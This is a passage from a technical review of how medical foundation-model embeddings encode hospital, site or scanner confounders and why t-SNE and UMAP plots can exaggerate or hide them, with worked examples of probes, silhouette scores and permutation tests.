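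The probe accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the patches and tests on the rest. The paper doesn't report whether all ten patches from a slide stayed in the same fold. If they didn't, a probe could identify a test patch's centre by recognising its slide from the training patches, and the 99.3% accuracy would be too high.

Models that identified the centre more accurately also tended to identify the cancer more accurately. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the good cancer results rest on features of the centre. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because in this dataset predicting the cancer from the centre alone is right only 25% of the time. Recognising slides could also help explain the pattern, since a probe that did so would do well on both tasks. Or the better models may simply encode more information of every kind. The team is right,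 though, that none of these accuracies shows how a model would perform at a new centre.

De Jong and colleagues also examined how the centre contributes to mistakes in classifying breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centres had supplied. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common class among the training patches closest to it. For each patch it got wrong, they checked which centres the neighbours that outvoted the right class came from. If the embeddings did not depend on the centre, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the closest ones came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases. This figure covers only the patches that the classifier got wrong, so it doesn't measure how common errors are.

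Nearest-neighbour classifiers may be unusually exposed because they use every coordinate, whereas a trained linear classifier could learn to ignore the ones that encode the centre. To check this, the team looked at the errors of a logistic regression. It was more likely to fail on the patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers had often misclassified because of the centre. This suggests that the linear classifier has the same weakness, but it isn't conclusive, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be hard for both classifiers, and its nearest neighbours might well resemble it only in the stain.

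### One disease, several hospitals

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reached similar conclusions at about the same time with a tighter design. The study used two collections, each limited to one organ and one disease: TCGA lung tumours from five sites, and CAMELYON16 lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals. It kept all of a patient's patches in either the training set or the test set, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a slide. For most of the nine models, a linear probe still identified the site for over 90% of the lung patches, and it was almost perfect on the lymph nodes.

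Kömen's team then used PCA on the lung patches, but reported accuracies instead of a coloured scatter plot. For four of the models, they kept only the first few principal components and used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the site. With UNI and Phikon, ten components did almost as well as the full embedding, which has 1,024 numbers in UNI's case. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30. The site must therefore account for a good part of the largest variation in these embeddings, and a PCA plot coloured by site would probably show some of it. When the team tested the components individually, many of the largest ones separated the sites, so deleting one or two would not remove the signature.

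Kömen and colleagues also picked a tumour patch at random and measured the distance from its embedding to those of other patches. On the same slide, tumour patches were closer than normal ones, as expected. But tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. The experiment used only one reference patch, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it. Still, a plot of such embeddings would probably place a tumour nearer to its own hospital's healthy tissue than to another hospital's tumours.

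The most obvious explanation is the colour of the stain, and pathologists have standard methods for adjusting slides to a common colour. Two of these methods lowered the accuracy of site prediction for every model, but most linear probes were still over 80% accurate on the lung patches and over 97% on the lymph nodes. Scanner type doesn't explain the lung result either. Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* that all the slides in that TCGA collection went through the same type of scanner. The remaining differences between sites could come from the thickness of the cut, subtler traces of the chemistry, or the patients themselves. Kömen and colleagues tried to match the sites on clinical data, but they concede that part of the signature may come from unknown biological differences, which a good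 embedding should preserve.

Sildnes's team made UMAP plots of Phikon-v2's embeddings for 10,000 and then 100,000 patches from five sites in the lung collection, and coloured the points by site. Several sites occupied regions of their own. The sites overlapped heavily in plots from a much smaller model that the team had trained on this collection alone. Linear probes showed the same difference, identifying the site with 63.2% accuracy from Phikon-v2's embeddings and 34% from the small model's, where guessing would give 20%.

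Sildnes and colleagues suggest that the small model may have much weaker batch effects, but it may also just have learned less. They did not test how well either model recognises anything medical, and de Jong's results suggest that such a test is needed. Alongside the ten foundation models, de Jong's team tried a model trained on a small dataset and designed to be robust. The centre could be identified from its embeddings only 69% of the time, but the cancer could be identified only 49% of the time.

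The two studies report site accuracies of 99.3% and 63.2% for the same model. Sildnes and colleagues used colour-normalised patches from one type of cancer and different sites, and they kept patients separate. Any of these choices could have lowered the accuracy. Because site accuracy depends on the slides as well as the model, comparing two models requires results from the same set of slides.

### Brain scans

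Brain scans show the same pattern, with more variation between datasets. Tao and colleagues studied BrainLM and SwiFT on three functional MRI datasets: FBIRN (schizophrenia), ADHD-200 (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) and ABIDE I (autism). The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the first 20 principal components of the embeddings. The "largest group" columns give the accuracy of always guessing the largest site or the more common diagnosis, calculated from the paper's participant counts.

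| Dataset | Sites | Site: largest group | Site: BrainLM | Site: SwiFT | Diagnosis: largest group | Diagnosis: BrainLM | Diagnosis: SwiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN | 7 | 19% | 54.6% | 44.3% | 51% | 48.5% | 65.0% |
| ADHD-200 | 9 | 28% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 64% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| ABIDE I | 17 | 17% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 52% | 52.1% | 47.9% |

Both models encode the site much better than the diagnosis. On ABIDE I, neither predicts autism better than chance, but both identify which of 17 sites a scan came from more than 80% of the time. The lower site accuracies on FBIRN make sense, because that study used a standard scanning protocol to reduce differences between sites.

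The PCA plots, which use no site labels, show clusters by site in all three datasets. The LDA plots evidently did use the labels, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. For ABIDE I, both kinds of plot show only the ten largest sites. In PCA plots coloured by diagnosis, the two models' embeddings show less structure than a simpler set of features, the correlations between activity in different brain regions. Those correlations also gave better diagnoses on ABIDE I (64%) and made the site harder to identify (67%), so the site signature isn't just an unavoidable property of the scans.

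Some clusters have an obvious cause. The ADHD-200 site that stands apart was the only one with a Philips 3-tesla scanner, and the outlying FBIRN site used a different make of scanner from most of the others and a different acquisition method. A cluster from Peking University is harder to explain. The university contributed three batches to ADHD-200, all with the same scanners and settings, but the third batch still formed a distinct group. Its participants were all boys and somewhat older on average than those in the other two batches, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the clusters. Colouring the points by scanner model would not have distinguished this batch from the other two.

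The FBIRN outlier also shows how a striking plot can mislead readers about the other sites. Tao and colleagues computed a statistic that compares distances between groups with distances within them. For BrainLM's embeddings, the site effect was larger on FBIRN (717) than on ADHD-200 (524) or ABIDE I (442), even though FBIRN had by far the lowest site accuracy. This is probably because one very distant site dominates the statistic, while the other six overlap.

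The team also tried to remove the site signature with ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts each site's averages and spreads to match the others. On ADHD-200, the accuracy of logistic regression in predicting site from BrainLM's embeddings fell from 94% to 27%, about the accuracy of always guessing the largest site. A nonlinear classifier still reached 64%, so checking the corrected embeddings with a linear probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the site signature was gone.

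### Photographs

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines why vision encoders, networks that turn ordinary photographs into embeddings, pick up traces of the camera and of image compression that people can't see. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the camera's manufacturer from the embeddings of a ResNet-50. It was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. This is the same kind of evidence as in the medical studies, but much weaker.

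The camera also had a small effect on which photographs the network rated as similar. In one test, the network had to find a matching photograph taken with a different type of camera, for instance a digital camera when the query came from a smartphone. Its success rate changed by 3.5 percentage points depending on whether the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query.

The paper's t-SNE plots show JPEG compression rather than cameras. The experiment behind them is more informative than any of the medical ones because the researchers created the confounder themselves. They assigned each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 compression settings, then trained several networks, varying the share of images that followed the assignment. For the plots, they processed every image from two classes with two settings.

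For the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the two classes formed separate groups and the two compression settings overlapped. When 80% of the training images followed the assignment, the classes began to mix and the settings began to separate. At 100%, the classes were almost completely mixed and the points were grouped by compression setting. Two classes are a small sample, but the plots changed as they should if they track what a network has learned to rely on. Stojnić and colleagues also found that as the association grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images that followed the same assignment as the training images. Like the rule that diagnosed patients by their hospital, the networks did worse on data without the association.

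The experiment also supports plotting the last layers instead of the early ones. Every network the team examined layer by layer encoded the compression setting strongly after two of its five blocks of layers. This information then faded in the deeper blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept growing in the one trained with a strong association. A plot of an early block would have made the two networks look much more alike than they were.

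### What a later classifier does with the site

Site clusters in the embeddings of a pathology or brain model mean only that a classifier built on those embeddings could use the site. Another of Kömen's experiments shows that the classifier's training labels largely determine whether it does.

The team trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from normal patches in CAMELYON16, using the same frozen foundation models but four mixes of training data. In the first mix, half of each hospital's patches were tumour. In the second and third, the tumour share rose to 67% and 83% at one hospital and fell to 33% and 17% at the other. In the last, one hospital supplied only tumour patches and the other only normal ones. The test set always reversed this last mix, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would get every patch wrong.

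Accuracy was above 90% with the balanced mix, noticeably lower with the 83% mix, and below chance with the last. The foundation models and the hospital signature in their embeddings were the same throughout, so a plot coloured by hospital would have looked much the same for the classifier that worked and the one that failed.

The experiment used only 14 slides from each hospital, but it also suggests that a stronger signature doesn't always mean more harm. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow held up somewhat better on the uneven mixes than the early model Ciga, even though their embeddings generally made the hospital easier to predict. Kömen and colleagues leave the reason open, but perhaps the newer models also encode the tumour more clearly, so a classifier relies less on information about the hospital.

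Tao and colleagues tested the extreme case with brain scans, taking healthy participants only from one ADHD-200 site and patients only from another. The classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, and did so again when they swapped the sites. Within either site alone, accuracy was no higher than 77%, and calling everyone healthy would score 72% at one site and 73% at the other. The perfect scores must therefore come almost entirely from differences between the sites.

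Real collections usually fall somewhere between these extremes, so it helps to calculate how well site alone predicts diagnosis. In the ADHD-200 data that Tao and colleagues used, two of the nine sites have no patients. A rule that gives everyone the more common diagnosis at their site would be right for 509 of the 760 participants, or 67%. The classifiers that used BrainLM's embeddings scored between 65% and 68%, and those that used SwiFT's scored between 68% and 71%, on a test set small enough that differences of a few points could be chance. These scores don't show whether the classifiers learned something about ADHD or only which site each scan came from. ABIDE I's plots also show site clusters, but its sites have similar shares of patients, so the same rule would be right only 55% of the time.

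## Which patterns in a projection can be trusted?

When a t-SNE or UMAP plot groups scans by hospital, scans in the same group tend to be near one another in the full embedding space. However, a wide gap between groups does not necessarily mean a strong hospital effect, mixed colours do not rule one out, and a stray scan may be more or less unusual than it looks.

### One plot from strong or weak clusters

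Bergam and colleagues proved several limits on what a t-SNE plot can reveal. Most of them follow from a simple fact about the algorithm. If you add the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of embeddings, t-SNE's possible outputs don't change. The affinity formula shows why. After the addition, the affinity of point i for point j is

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + C) / 2σᵢ²).

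Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in an affinity's numerator and denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels and leaves the original affinity. The perplexity setting also picks the same σᵢ, because the affinities have the same entropy. t-SNE's objective depends on the data only through these affinities, so the algorithm can produce exactly the same layouts. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also leaves the affinities unchanged, since σᵢ scales in proportion.

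Giving each embedding its own extra coordinate, set to √(C/2) for that embedding and to zero for all the others, adds a constant C to every squared distance between embeddings. Random noise spread over thousands of coordinates has nearly the same effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance.

The constant does change how well separated the groups are. Bergam and colleagues measure this with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

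(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score of the dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the groups are far apart compared with their width, about 0 when there is no separation, and negative when points are closer to another group than to their own.

Suppose there are 100 images from each of two hospitals. Any two images from the same hospital are 1 apart, and any two from different hospitals are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 within a hospital and √109 ≈ 10.44 between hospitals, which lowers the score to about 0.04. t-SNE can produce the same two clusters for both datasets.

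The general theorem is that for any grouped dataset and any fraction of its silhouette score, another dataset has that fraction of the score and exactly the same t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues also built a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each. The counterpart's clusters are barely separated, yet its t-SNE plot is almost indistinguishable from the original's. The width of the gap between two hospitals on a t-SNE plot is therefore very weak evidence of the size of the hospital effect.

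Shrinking all the distances in a dataset and then adding a constant can make its points as nearly equidistant as one likes without changing its t-SNE layouts. Nearly equidistant data can therefore yield any plot that t-SNE can produce. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got strikingly different plots depending on the changes. They designed these changes, so the experiment doesn't show that random noise would produce equally neat plots. But points in high-dimensional embeddings are often nearly equidistant, so very small differences in distance can determine what their plots look like.

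Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation but doesn't remove the problem. In tests on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar t-SNE plots after PCA.

### Outliers and a single added point

t-SNE also understates how extreme an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues take the width of the empty gap between the outlier and the other points and divide it by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). In the original data this ratio can be as large as you like. In a t-SNE layout it can't exceed 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows, and in practice it seldom exceeds 0.2.

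The optimisation pulls outliers in to correct a mismatch between the two sets of affinities. In the original space, a point's affinities for the others add up to 1 however remote it is, so after averaging, an outlier still accounts for at least 1/(2n) of the total. In the plane, its share depends on its distance from the others and would be much smaller if it were far away.

Bergam and colleagues show the effect on a dataset of financial transactions in which 492 of 284,807 are fraudulent. They plotted a subset of 5,050 points, 50 of them frauds. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. t-SNE could likewise mix a few scans from a faulty machine in with the other scans.

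t-SNE can also hide whole clusters. The team drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed both clusters clearly. They then added one point at the mean of the data, and the two clusters vanished from the plot. PCA was hardly affected.

A single point can do this because, in many dimensions, points tend to be closer to their cluster's centre than to each other. If each of 2,000 coordinates has a variance of 1 within a cluster, two points from the same cluster are about √(2 × 2,000) = 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 = 45 from the centre. When the two clusters' centres are fairly close together, a point added at the overall mean becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes much of the affinity that would otherwise go to members of their own cluster. Lower perplexities make this worse. At a perplexity of 1, one added point can make an unclustered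 dataset and a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 give identical outputs.

Bergam and colleagues found a similar effect in embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points at carefully chosen in-between positions halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot, but adding 1,100 remote outliers had no such effect. Nobody deliberately adds such in-between points to a medical dataset, but near-blank images might end up close to the average. A t-SNE plot without hospital clusters is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings don't have any.

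### Does UMAP have the same problems?

There are experiments on UMAP but no proofs. Bergam and colleagues ran it on the cell data and the impostor, and got the same clusters in somewhat different positions. Judging by UMAP's formulas, this may be because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which points are nearest neighbours, so UMAP connects the same pairs. Only the strengths of the connections change, and Damrich and Hamprecht found that these strengths hardly affect the picture.

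Switching from t-SNE to UMAP is not much of a safeguard. UMAP was just as unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. A single added point disrupted it less, although several could change the shapes of clusters considerably. It also pulled in remote outliers and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE leaves them at the edge.

### What the plots still get right

The impostor datasets prove only a limited amount, because adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change which distances are larger. Every point in the impostor therefore has the same nearest neighbour as before, the same second nearest, and so on. If the original plot suggests that images from hospital A mostly have other images from A as neighbours, this is equally true of the impostor. The plot is misleading about how much closer those neighbours are, but a search for confounders often begins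 by asking which images are neighbours.

Some proofs also support t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase and concluded that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, pointed out that this argument shows each cluster shrinks, but the shrunken clusters could still land on top of one another. Their analysis gives conditions under which the clusters stay apart in the plot. Real data may not meet those conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments by Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) in which t-SNE represented well-clustered real datasets poorly, even after tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions.

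Under these guarantees, strong clusters in the embeddings should appear as clusters in the plot, but the plot can also show clusters when the embeddings have no strong ones.

Cancelling the constant can also be useful. Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in increasing numbers of dimensions, from 250 to 4,000. The distances became more alike as the dimensions increased, but the t-SNE plot looked much the same. The two clusters were real, and a method that reproduced the distances faithfully would have made them hard to see. The same property can therefore exaggerate a trivial difference or reveal a real one hidden by noise, and you can't tell which has happened from the plot alone.

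### Too many neighbours for a flat map

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that some of these distortions are unavoidable for any method. They represent a dataset only by its neighbour graph, which lists the pairs of points that are neighbours. In one version of their definition, a map preserves the graph if, for some radius r, all neighbours end up less than r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. Almost all graphs on n points need roughly n/15 dimensions for this in ordinary Euclidean space. For 1,000 points, that is more than 60 dimensions, compared with the two available in a plot.

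A two-dimensional projection can't accurately show a hub, which is a point with many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. In a plane, at most five points can lie within a distance r of a centre and still be more than r from one another, so a sixth neighbour must be drawn either too far from the hub or too close to another neighbour. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean is a hub.

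"Almost all" here means almost all possible graphs, weighted equally. A typical one connects each point to about half of the others at random, and no real set of embeddings looks like that. Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and graphs with built-in clusters. Most of these also need more dimensions as the number of points grows, but the growth is roughly logarithmic, which is a much milder obstacle. They also say that the result concerns local neighbourhoods and doesn't contradict the proofs that t-SNE can display overall clusters. The result is therefore a reason to distrust claims about individual points in a plot ("this scan's closest match came from hospital B") more than claims about large groups.

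*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) shows that, in one setting, the t-SNE loss stays above a fixed positive constant for all large datasets, no matter where the points are placed in the projection.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Most of the practical debate about these plots has been in single-cell biology, where each point is a cell described by the activity of its genes. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that t-SNE and UMAP plots do more harm than good in that field, even for exploration.

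One study compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, the fraction of neighbours on either list that appear on only one, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the lists would share about 14 of their 30 neighbours. Larger datasets generally did worse. Reducing the data to 50 principal components also lost many neighbours, so some of the loss happens before t-SNE or UMAP is applied.

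Chari and Pachter also wrote a program that forces cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Chari and Pachter took this as a sign that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. Both of the elephant measures are about distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues therefore added measures based on neighbours and clusters, and across three datasets the difference was large:

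| Measure (10 nearest neighbours) | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type predicted correctly from neighbours on the plot | above 90% | below 62% |
| Neighbours in the full data that are still neighbours on the plot | 15% to 40% | below 5% |

The two teams agree that even the better plots lose most individual neighbours. But the points that replace them tend to be nearby in the full data and of the same cell type. Clustering algorithms had assigned the cell types, which could have biased the comparison towards plots that display clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

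I find the reply convincing about the elephant, but it deliberately addresses only that argument.

  

Chari and Pachter's findings about mixing matter more for confounders, and Lause and colleagues do not respond to them. One dataset combined cells from mouse embryos grown in the uterus with cells from embryos grown outside it. Chari and Pachter calculated the fraction of each cell's neighbours that came from the same condition. With one way of scaling the data, the conditions were well mixed in the full space but less mixed in the UMAP plot. With another, some populations were completely unmixed in the full space, but the plot looked well mixed. If the conditions had been hospitals, the first plot would have exaggerated a confounder and the second would have hidden one.

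The review by de Bodt and colleagues sides mostly with the defenders, though it isn't independent, since its authors include Kobak and Leland McInnes, who introduced UMAP. It treats plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means, and lists batch effects, wrong labels and duplicated samples among the problems that plots have exposed. It also acknowledges distortions. In the genetic data, a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. In data from developing brain tissue, t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters and didn't show the continuous development. Slow drift in a scanner over several years might likewise look like a few distinct batches.

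Both camps accept that these plots distort distances and should not be used for measurement, but they disagree about whether the plots are worth making at all. They probably are for confounder checks, because a false alarm does little harm if a proper test follows. Chari and Pachter's results are a good reason not to treat a well-mixed plot as proof that there is no confounder.

### Repeating the plot and comparing it with PCA

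The easiest check is to rerun t-SNE or UMAP with several random seeds and several perplexities or neighbour counts, such as 5, 30 and 100. A cluster of samples from one hospital deserves little confidence if it appears in only one run out of ten. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* warns that the number of clusters in a t-SNE plot can depend strongly on the perplexity. Chari and Pachter found that changing the perplexity from 5 to 50 could make a cell population seem to exist in only one of two conditions.

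Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems. Repeating the plot only identifies patterns that depend on the starting positions or the settings. It can't show that the plot exaggerates a gap, because the impostor datasets have the same possible layouts as the originals at every perplexity.

PCA can reveal the exaggeration because each axis can be labeled with its share of the variance. In the example with 100 images from each hospital, the first principal component separates the hospitals and accounts for 80% of the variance. After the constant is added, it still separates them but accounts for only 4%. The PCA axis labels show this drop, while the t-SNE plots are the same in both cases. PCA also keeps extreme outliers visible. However, a hospital effect that accounts for little variance may not appear in the first two components. If t-SNE shows hospital clusters and PCA doesn't,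 the next step is therefore to measure the separation directly.

### Measuring separation in the full space

The silhouette score needs only distances and group labels, so a researcher can compute it on the original embeddings with hospital as the label. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances in many dimensions are a poor guide to real groups, while Bergam and colleagues would say the plots exaggerate the separation between groups. Under either interpretation, a score computed on the plotted points doesn't measure the separation in the embeddings.

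As with colouring, it makes sense to compute the score separately for sick and healthy patients. Otherwise, the hospitals in the two-hospital collection would get a positive score even if the embeddings encoded only the disease.

A probe's results can conflict sharply with the silhouette score, as they did with the robustness index for Virchow2. In the example where the silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, the added constant can come entirely from extra coordinates unrelated to the hospital. A linear rule can give these coordinates zero weight and still identify the hospital of every image. High probe accuracy is therefore a reason to keep investigating even when the silhouette score is low.

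Always guessing "hospital A" would be right for 90% of the 500 sick patients, so the probe's accuracy needs to be compared with that baseline. Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret because the same guess scores 50%.

### A permutation test

A silhouette score of 0.04 or a balanced accuracy of 56% might be due to chance. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that high. The researcher shuffles the hospital labels many times, recomputes the measure each time, and counts how many shuffles score at least as high as the real labels. The embeddings stay fixed, so the researcher doesn't have to rerun the model or the projection.

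The researcher has to shuffle the hospital labels within each class. Suppose that the embeddings encode the disease perfectly but not the hospital. A probe can still predict the hospital correctly for 90% of the 1,000 patients by outputting "A" for the sick and "B" for the healthy. If the researcher shuffles the labels across all patients, accuracy falls to about 50%, and the real 90% looks like strong evidence of a hospital signature. If the researcher shuffles them separately among the sick and the healthy, 450 of the 500 sick patients still have the label A after every shuffle. The probe then scores 90% on the shuffled labels too, so its 90% on the real labels is no longer evidence of a hospital signature.

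A small example can be worked out in full. Twelve patients have these values along some direction in the embedding space:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 11, 12 |
| Healthy | 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

Among the sick, A's average is 14.5 and B's is 11.5, a difference of 3. Among the healthy, the averages are 5 and 2.75, a difference of 2.25. The test statistic is the sum of the two differences, 5.25.

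There are 15 ways to choose which two of the six sick patients have the label B, and 15 ways to choose which two of the six healthy patients have the label A, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 arrangements. Three of them give a sum of 5.25 or more: the real one, one with differences of 3 and 3, and one with 2.25 and 3. Three mirror images give −5.25 or less. The p-value, the share of arrangements at least as extreme as the real one in either direction, is 6/225, or 0.027. The large difference between sick and healthy patients does not affect the p-value.

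Real collections have too many possible label arrangements to list, so researchers draw a random sample of shuffles. If k of N shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 shuffles, it can't be lower than 0.001. If the measure is a probe's accuracy, researchers have to retrain the probe after every shuffle.

The researcher should shuffle hospital labels between patients, never between individual images. If a slide contributes ten patches, all ten need the same new label, because patches from one slide resemble each other whatever the hospital. Shuffling them one by one overstates how unusual the real labels are. If the hospitals' patients also differ in age, the researcher can shuffle within age bands as well. If one hospital supplied only sick patients and the other only healthy ones, the test can't be used, because all the patients in each class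 have the same hospital label.

With enough patients, even a tiny difference between hospitals will give a small p-value, so a paper should also report the size of the difference, using the silhouette score or the probe's accuracy.

### Testing many variables

Scan files and patient records can easily contain 40 variables, and it is easy to colour a plot by each one. If each variable is tested at the usual 5% level, an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 will look like confounders even when none of them is related to the embeddings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Inspecting the plots without a formal test doesn't avoid the problem, because people will still notice the most striking of the 40. Trying several layers, projections and perplexities adds more comparisons.

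The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 variables, each p-value has to be at most 0.00125, which takes at least 799 shuffles to reach. The correction is stricter than necessary when the variables overlap, as hospital, scanner model and field strength usually do. To allow for the overlap, the researcher can use a permutation test that shuffles each patient's whole set of variables as a unit, again within each class, computes all 40 measures on a common scale, and records only the largest. A measure from the unshuffled data counts as significant if it exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of the shuffles.

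Another approach is to split the patients in half, explore one half freely, and test only the most suspicious variable on the other half. This requires only one test at the 5% level, however many plots came before it. But each half has fewer patients, so weak effects are harder to detect.

In a first search, it may be better to keep the 5% level and accept about two false alarms. A follow-up test on new patients will usually show that they are false, but a real confounder that narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold may never be tested again.

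## Does the classifier use the variable that the projection shows?

A permutation test can confirm that a network's embeddings encode the hospital, but it can't show that the hospital affects the network's scores. A classifier uses the hospital only if the same patient would get a different score from a scan made at another hospital. Networks encode many variables that make little or no difference to the score.

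### A Parkinson's classifier whose features predict the scanner

Souza, Winder and colleagues, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, examined a network that distinguishes people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people by their MRI scans. The data came from 1,880 people at 41 sites, which used 19 scanner models, and the network classified 74% of the test scans correctly. Linear probes trained on the network's final embedding predicted sex with 75% accuracy, scanner with 79% and site with 71%, although the network had received none of this information during training.

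The figure for sex is weaker than it looks. Men made up 262 of the 402 people in the test set, so always guessing "male" would be right 65% of the time. The probe recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. The results for scanner and site are more striking because there were so many possible answers.

Sex alone could hardly have served as a shortcut to the diagnosis, because men made up 62.5% of the patients and 62.7% of the healthy people. The network may still use sex, though. Men have larger brains on average, so a network that detects shrinkage may need to account for sex to identify an unusually small brain, which would be a legitimate use of the variable.

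Scanner and site, however, were both associated with the diagnosis. One source of scans, OASIS, supplied only healthy people. Souza and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the network exploited this association. The analysis estimates how much of the link between the true and the predicted diagnosis runs through a third variable, for which they used the site that the probe predicted. The indirect effect, through the site, was 1.499, and the direct effect was 1.490. For the scanner, the indirect effect was 0.728 and the direct effect was 2.003. They concluded that both variables partly mediate the predictions.

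That may be right, but the predicted site comes from the same embedding as the predicted diagnosis, which weakens the analysis. Since OASIS scanned only healthy people, a probe can predict the site more accurately by assigning healthy-looking brains to OASIS. The predicted site then contains information about anatomy, so a classifier that used only anatomy could also appear to use the site.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why a probe can't show whether a classifier uses a variable. Two tasks can draw on the same features and still be unrelated, because each task weights the features differently. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the classifier's score is h₁ + h₂. Switching to another scanner raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1. A probe can identify the scanner from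 h₁ − h₂, but the switch doesn't change the score.

If the scanner shifts the embedding h by a vector δ, the score w·h + b changes by w·δ. A probe can identify the scanner whenever δ is large compared with the other variation in the embeddings. The change in the score also depends on w, the weights of the original output layer, which the probe does not use.

### Plotting the scores within each class

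A simple test uses only the model's outputs. The researcher takes patients with the same true diagnosis, plots their scores in a separate strip for each hospital, and compares the strips. Plotting s is better than plotting the probability, because a large shift in s barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

In the two-hospital collection, the visible signs of disease were correct 80% of the time, and 90% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B were sick. The table gives the average score for a model that uses only the signs and for one that combines the signs with the hospital in the statistically best way.

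| Average score s | Sick, A | Sick, B | Healthy, A | Healthy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Signs and hospital | 3.03 | −1.37 | 1.37 | −3.03 |

In both classes, the hospitals differ by about 4.4 for the second model and not at all for the first. Without the split by diagnosis, even the first model would average 0.67 at A and −0.67 at B, because more of A's patients are sick.

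*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found signs of such a shift in chest X-rays. It combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. A network trained to identify the hospital misclassified only 14 of 30,450 test images from these two hospitals. In a PCA of the images' embeddings, the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did.

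The team measured its pneumonia models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

The AUC is higher on the combined set because that set adds pairs of patients from different hospitals. If pneumonia was as common in the test set as in the whole collection, about 73% of all pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. To reach an AUC of 0.931, the model must have ranked at least 98% of these pairs correctly. It ranked the same Mount Sinai patients above patients without pneumonia at their own hospital only 80.5% of the time. So among people without pneumonia, those at Mount Sinai must have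 had much higher scores than those at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

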